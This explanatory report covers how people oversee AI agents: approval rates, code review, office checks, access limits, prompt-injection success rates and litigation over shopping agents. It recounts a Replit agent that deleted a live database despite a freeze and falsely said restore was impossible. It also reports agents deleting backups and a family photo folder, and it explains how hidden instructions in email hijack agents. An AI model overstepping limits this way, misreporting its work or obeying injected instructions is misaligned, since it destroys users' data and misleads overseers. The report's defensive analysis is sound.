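Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from customers' own software that uses Claude. The researchers couldn't read the underlying data for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify it.

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns for people with around 10 sessions to about 9% for experienced users. A turn is the period from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most of these interruptions didn't come during hour-long turns.

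Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs attention. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns pass without stepping in.

A higher interruption rate doesn't necessarily mean closer supervision. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to give context or a correction in only about 3% of turns. New users can also reject an action when asked to approve it instead of interrupting, so the higher rate among experienced users may partly reflect objections that new users make by denying approval.

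Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. The product also required approvals by default at the time, so new users started with that form of oversight whether or not they preferred it. People who reach 750 sessions are unusually heavy users and may have trusted the agent more from the start.

The figures show that people gave up many of the approvals and interrupted somewhat more, but not how many errors either method caught. If people refuse only about one dangerous command in seven, as in the August test, giving up approvals removes less protection than it might seem. Interrupting helps only if the user is watching, though, and Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off.

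Less supervision could also be reasonable if the agents have improved. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so the success rate isn't independent evidence that staff missed no errors.

People appear to be less involved in complex work than in simple work. In the customer data, they were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical when a job has many steps, even though more steps give the agent more chances to go wrong.

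Agents can also ask for help. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of the times Claude Code stopped itself, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 11% to get approval for an action. These questions direct the user's attention to a specific decision, but on long desktop tasks, agents often guessed instead of asking.

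### Review when code output doubles

The main human check on code usually comes at the end, when another programmer reviews the pull request. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this check at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The paper used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

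The company roughly reached its target by April 2026. Its review process changed at the same time:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so pull requests per reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total also tripled, their number grew about ninefold.

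The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of time for detailed review, and most of the extra work got a quick approval, though some of those changes may have needed nothing more.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. Perhaps people skipped reviewing the changes that least needed it, or automated review caught enough of the problems. But these measures don't cover service failures or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, and they miss bugs that nobody has noticed.

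The company also had unusually good conditions for using AI, including no spending limits on AI tools, so other companies may not get the same results. Its target was based on the number of merged pull requests, which rises when reviewers approve more quickly.

### Code merged without a human review

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 agent-written changes merged into public GitHub projects in May and early June 2026. Each project belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars (bookmarks by other users). No human reviewer had looked at 44.3% of the changes. People reviewed 87.5% of the changes by Cursor's agent but only 33.3% of those by Claude Code, though the sample for each agent is small and the products may attract different kinds of projects.

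Amplifying doesn't count the author of a pull request as its reviewer, so if a developer reads every line their agent wrote and then merges it, the pull request counts as unreviewed. The developer's own reading is still a weaker check than a second person's review, because the developer may repeat a misunderstanding from the original instructions.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. Many of the rest had been reviewed only by agents, so only about 16% of the total had a recorded review involving a person. According to the study, maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a comment, so a missing record doesn't prove that nobody looked.

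Programmers also merged unreviewed code before they had agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compares merged pull requests in open-source AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of those with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it.

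By June 2026, the number of human comments per line had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for the others. Much of this decline could come from volume alone, since the median regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code. The same number of comments spread over three times as much code would reduce comments per line to about a third.

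Reviewers are using AI to keep up. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. This can save time, but a reviewer who reads only the AI's explanation may miss its errors. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors at AI companies ask staff to explain selected work without AI assistance. If staff can't, the auditors would pause any release that depends on that work.

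### Checking office work

Most of this evidence comes from software, where a reviewer can run tests and see which lines have changed. Anthropic cautions that its findings may not apply to fields where checking an agent's work requires the same expertise as doing it, and says checking may take significant effort in law, medicine and finance.

Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that handled email, travel and purchases over the course of a day. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

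The 34 people who had to approve every action let through 40% of the unnecessary ones. Most of them allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Excluding that call, they let through 32%. Every prompt described the action in plain language, so hard-to-read commands can't explain these approvals. Participants spent about eight seconds per decision on average.

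Another group could set rules in advance for each type of action, choosing whether the agent was allowed to take it, forbidden to take it or required to ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions they were asked about. Some of this group joined after random assignment ended, so the comparison between groups is less certain. People in every group reported a high sense of control, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much a person catches.

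The simulation used no real money or private data, and participants might have been stricter with their own. But Yan's test was easier than much office work in one respect, because people only had to recognise an action nobody had requested. A prompt to approve an expense claim with a misread amount wouldn't stand out in that way.

Yan's study covers people approving an agent's actions, not checking its finished documents. A manager can check a finished report for missing sections and totals that don't add up, but needs the source data to check the figures themselves. In the Treasury question described earlier, the agent subtracted correctly from the wrong 1934 figure, so a reviewer who repeated only the subtraction would have approved the answer.

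Checking some documents also requires knowledge the reviewer doesn't have. A sales manager might ask an agent to draft a contract because the company has no lawyer, and then be unable to tell whether an important clause is enforceable. Hiring a lawyer to check the contract may cost almost as much as having the lawyer write it.

Checking a sample takes less time and catches mistakes that affect the whole batch, but it can easily miss a single wrong payment. Suppose the reviewer compares five of the forty expense claims with their receipts. If the agent has entered the wrong year on every claim, the first comparison will reveal it. If only one claim has a wrong amount, five random checks have a 12.5% chance of finding it, and the reviewer would need to check 36 claims for a 90% chance.

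A well-designed workflow can make complete checks faster. If it shows each receipt beside the amount the agent entered, the reviewer can compare the two without searching through email. It can also list any receipts without a claim, which a reviewer who sees only the submitted claims would miss.

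## Access, malicious instructions and actions that cannot be undone

Discovering in review that an agent has paid the wrong supplier doesn't bring the money back. The damage from an error depends largely on what the agent could access at the time. A company can set that access in advance, without predicting which error will occur.

### One wrong instruction at three levels of access

Suppose a company has stopped using a travel agency called Alden Travel. A manager confuses it with Alder Travel, which the company still uses, and tells an agent, "We've dropped Alder Travel. Remove them everywhere." Because the mistake is in her instruction, an agent that follows it perfectly will still do harm.

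If the agent has only a copy of the company's code repository, it deletes the code that imports bookings from Alder and opens a pull request. The live program keeps running because nobody has merged the change. When the manager notices her mistake, she closes the pull request, and the company has lost a few minutes of computing time.

If the agent has a browser logged in to the company's Alder account, it cancels four upcoming trips. The company can use the site's order history to rebook them, but two of the tickets were non-refundable, so it has to pay for those twice, and the fares for the other two have gone up.

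With access to the company's mail and accounts, the agent can do much more. It deletes three years of correspondence with Alder and removes the agency from the list of approved suppliers, which blocks a $9,400 payment due on Friday. It also emails Alder to end the contract. An administrator can probably recover the deleted messages if the mail provider keeps them for a few weeks, and somebody can put Alder back on the list and pay the invoice late. But Alder has read the email, so the company can no longer decide alone whether the contract continues.

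The company can restore its own code without asking anyone. Restoring the mail depends on the provider's rules, and restoring the contract requires another business to agree. In general, the more people outside the company an action affects, the harder it is to undo.

Disclosure is the extreme case of an action that cannot be undone, because nobody can make a recipient forget a customer list. An agent that can read private data and send messages can cause this kind of loss even if it can't delete or change anything.

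### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An outsider can also try to give the agent a harmful instruction, which is called prompt injection. The harness puts the user's request and the contents of an email into the same context, and the model takes in both as text. Developers train models to follow the user and treat the email as information, but this learned tendency doesn't always hold. An employee would find it odd if an invoice asked for the company's customer list, but a model may act on the request.

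Agents that read email and web pages are especially exposed to malicious instructions because the text can come from strangers. Anyone who knows an employee's email address can send text to the agent that sorts that employee's mail. A shop's web page may include reviews and advertisements that the shop didn't write. A coding agent that works on its company's own files reads much less text from strangers, unless it also searches the web or opens bug reports from the public.

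Willison uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send information out. An outsider can steal data through such an agent, and removing any one of the three abilities blocks the theft. An agent that processes invoices from the company's mail usually has all three. If an agent can delete files, an outsider can also use it for sabotage, even if it can't send anything out.

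### How often injected instructions succeed

Developers measure the risk by having people or programs attack an agent in a test environment. The number of attempts matters, because an attacker who fails once can try again. Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, give these results for Claude:

| Setting | Model | Size of test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 200 attempts | 0% |
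| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 1 attempt | 17.8% without added safeguards |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 200 attempts | 78.6% without added safeguards, 57.1% with them |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 129 scenarios | 0% |

The Opus 4.6 figures date from February and come from VentureBeat. The browser figure comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. It applies to Anthropic's own software, so a company that runs the same model in another harness may not have the same protection.

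The computer-use figures are probably too high for current models. Anthropic reports in its system card for Opus 5 that resistance to prompt injection improved more than anything else in its agent safety tests, with gains in coding, browser use and computer use.

If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had carried an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached a 79% success rate in eight attempts. They needed 200 to reach about the same rate, so the agent must have resisted some attacks almost every time and others hardly at all.

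A result of 0% in 129 scenarios doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If attacks succeeded in 2.3% of scenarios like these, a test of this size would still find no successes about one time in twenty. Real attackers can also look for situations the test left out.

Some of the improvement comes from software around the model. In earlier browser tests, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment. 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, and new safeguards reduced this to 1.4%. These are percentages of individual attacks, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages of scenarios in which at least one of several attempts succeeded.

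In independent tests, the success rate of attacks varied widely between models. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, published the rates at which attacks succeed within 15 attempts. The lowest was 2.3%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic's models were close behind, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The highest was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open-weight model, which companies can download and run themselves. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that switches its mail agent to Nemotron or Kimi to save money could lose most of its protection without noticing any change in ordinary work.

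Even the low rates are a problem for products with many users. If a success rate of 2% within 15 attempts held in real offices, an attacker who made 15 attempts at each of 1,000 companies would succeed at about 20 of them.

The tests may also be getting too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests, so their scores can hardly improve further. But a near-perfect score on an old test is weak evidence of how an agent would fare against a new kind of attack. OpenAI's sensible response was to train a model to attack its other models and find weaknesses before release. The company acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

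### A database, a course platform and a folder of photographs

An agent can do serious damage without any outsider being involved. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It then wrote that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin tried the restore function himself and it worked.

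The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and nothing in the software stopped the agent from changing the live data. Replit responded by separating the database the agent uses during development from the one customers use. With that separation, the same command would have destroyed only test data.

A 2026 case shows why backups have to be kept where the agent cannot delete them. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online school DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes them according to a written description. Terraform's record of the existing servers was on his old computer, so Terraform began to build duplicates, and he asked the agent to remove them. While doing so, the agent loaded the old record, which also listed the school's live systems, and ran a command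 that deletes everything in the record.

Grigorev says this deleted the course platform, two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a remaining copy and restored the data about a day later. Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection. He also now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't control and runs destructive commands himself. The agent's mistake would have been much less serious if the same command could not have deleted the backups.

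Office agents can cause similar losses for people who have never managed a server. In February 2026, the investor Nick Davidov asked Cowork to tidy the desktop of his wife's computer. Cowork asked to delete temporary Office files, and he agreed. It also deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs. It used a typed command, so the files didn't go to the rubbish bin. Davidov got them back from Apple's iCloud, which keeps deleted files for a limited time.

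He had approved a different deletion. Giving Cowork a copy of the folders, or a folder without the photographs, would have prevented the loss. Instead, recovering them depended on a backup service that happened to be running and on his noticing the loss before the service's time limit expired.

All three owners recovered their data, but this doesn't mean most people do. Stories of dramatic recoveries get more attention, and someone who loses a single old contract may not notice for a year.

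### What the limits prevent and what they cost

The most dependable limits work even when the model does not behave as intended. The table lists the main ones and the tasks that each makes harder or impossible.

| Limit | What it prevents | Work it rules out or slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Damage to files, networks and accounts outside it | Jobs that need live systems, or files that nobody has copied in |
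| Separate account for the agent | Use of everything the employee can open | Work on sites that allow only one login, or that only a named person may do |
| Least access (only the permissions the job needs) | Changes to data that the agent only has to read | Repairs and extra steps that nobody planned for |
| Drafts instead of sending | Messages that leave before anyone has read them | Overnight replies and other fully unattended work |
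| Backups | Permanent loss of stored data | Very little, but restoring an old copy erases later work too |
| Logs | Uncertainty about what the agent did | Work with data that the company may not keep a record of |
| Spending caps | Losses above a set amount | Legitimate purchases above that amount |
| Administrators' controls | Employees connecting an agent to systems the company has put off limits | Useful workflows that nobody has approved yet |

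Several of these limits would have reduced the damage from the manager's instruction about Alder Travel. If the agent could only save emails as drafts, Alder would never have received the notice. If the agent had its own account that could read the supplier list but not change it, the invoice would have gone through on Friday. That restriction would also have made the agent less convenient, because it couldn't have removed Alden Travel, the supplier the company really had dropped.

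If the agent has a separate account, an administrator can also close it without locking the employee out. A separate account makes the log clearer too. If the agent uses the manager's own login, the travel site's history may show only that the manager cancelled four trips, even though the agent cancelled them.

Logs don't prevent damage, but people need them to repair it. For example, they need a record of the old names to undo the renaming of the receipts. The log should be kept where the agent can't edit it, and it should come from the harness or the program the agent used, because an agent's own account of an accident can be wrong, as it was in Lemkin's case.

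Restoring a whole database from a backup also erases the correct work done since the backup was made. If the database is copied at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes some records at 4 p.m., restoring the copy brings back those records but erases 14 hours of everyone else's work. A system that keeps earlier versions of each record can restore only the deleted ones. Neither method can reverse a payment or recall an email that the agent has already sent.

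An agent's spending cap needs to take into account how often somebody checks its purchases. If the cap is $500 a day and somebody checks the card statement weekly, the agent could spend $3,500 on the wrong things before anyone noticed. A lower cap reduces this loss but stops more ordinary purchases. For routine orders, a list of approved suppliers may be more useful because it prevents even small payments to strangers.

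Administrators' controls are useful mainly because an individual employee can't click past them. A company can let its staff connect an agent to their calendars but not to the payroll system. Permission prompts leave that decision to whoever is using the agent, and most testers in Anthropic's coding study approved a dangerous command. But the person who sets a company's rules may not know the work, and employees who find the rules too strict may use a private account that the company can't see.

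A builder can limit the damage from prompt injection by separating the agent that reads from the one that acts. One agent opens suppliers' emails and fills in a form that accepts only a date, an amount and a name from the approved list. A second agent prepares the payments from the form and never sees the emails. A hidden instruction can then do little more than change the amount, which a script can compare with the purchase order. This works for invoices because every payment requires the same few facts. It wouldn't suit an agent that answers customers' complaints, since that agent must read and reply to whatever customers write.

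A limit may also cover only some of the routes an agent can take, as the Codex sandbox does. An agent whose commands can't reach the network may still be able to send data through a connector. Before relying on a limit, somebody should check every way the agent can get to the same data.

### Acting on another company's website

An agent can also act on systems that belong to neither its user nor its developer. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In everyday use, the question is usually whether a customer may use an agent to access an account on somebody else's site.

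The account holder's permission isn't always enough for an agent to use a site, because the site's owner can set conditions too. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on the public parts of the site. Ordering requires an account, so even an agent that identified itself would break the terms by placing an order.

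Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, Perplexity's web browser with an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents weren't welcome, and objected that Comet didn't send a label to show when an agent was at work. Such a label would have let Amazon block the agent. In March 2026, a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon customers' accounts while the case continued.

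A federal appeals court lifted the order on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls this the first ruling by such a court on whether agents acting for users can legally enter online platforms. The decision turned on how Comet works:

1. The user asks the agent to find something on Amazon.
2. The browser, which runs on the user's own computer, loads the page from Amazon.
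3. The agent sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions on what to do next.
5. The browser on the user's computer carries them out.

The federal law against computer hacking punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization. Amazon argued that Perplexity did this because its servers directed the agent in its Comet browser. Perplexity compared Comet to an ordinary browser that fills in the customer's address at checkout. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote for the court that the user accesses Amazon, using the agent as a tool, and that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. He also warned that Amazon's reading could expose customers to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

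The court decided only that, on the evidence so far, Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking law and a similar California law. This doesn't establish a general right to use agents. The court didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways for what its agent does, and it said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. It also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent would count as entering the site itself, so the answer might differ for an agent that runs in its developer's cloud and contacts the shop from there.

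Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed.

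Perplexity asked the judge to dismiss Amazon's amended suit at a hearing on 20 November. The judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the agent on iPhones and iPads to go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). No court has yet made a final decision on whether Perplexity broke the law or Amazon's terms.

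In September, Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It also says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

The comparison with delivery apps is partly fair, because a shop has to deal with the complaints if an agent orders the wrong thing. But a delivery app takes orders from the public under its own brand, while a shopping agent uses one customer's account at that customer's request, much as a human assistant would. Amazon also has commercial reasons to object. It sells its own agents, and Perplexity says Amazon wants customers to see its advertising, which an agent ignores.

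The August ruling removes some of the legal risk for a company that wants an agent to place orders on a supplier's website, but the supplier can still forbid agents in its terms and block those it detects. If the supplier closes the company's account for breaking those terms, the company's human buyers also lose access.
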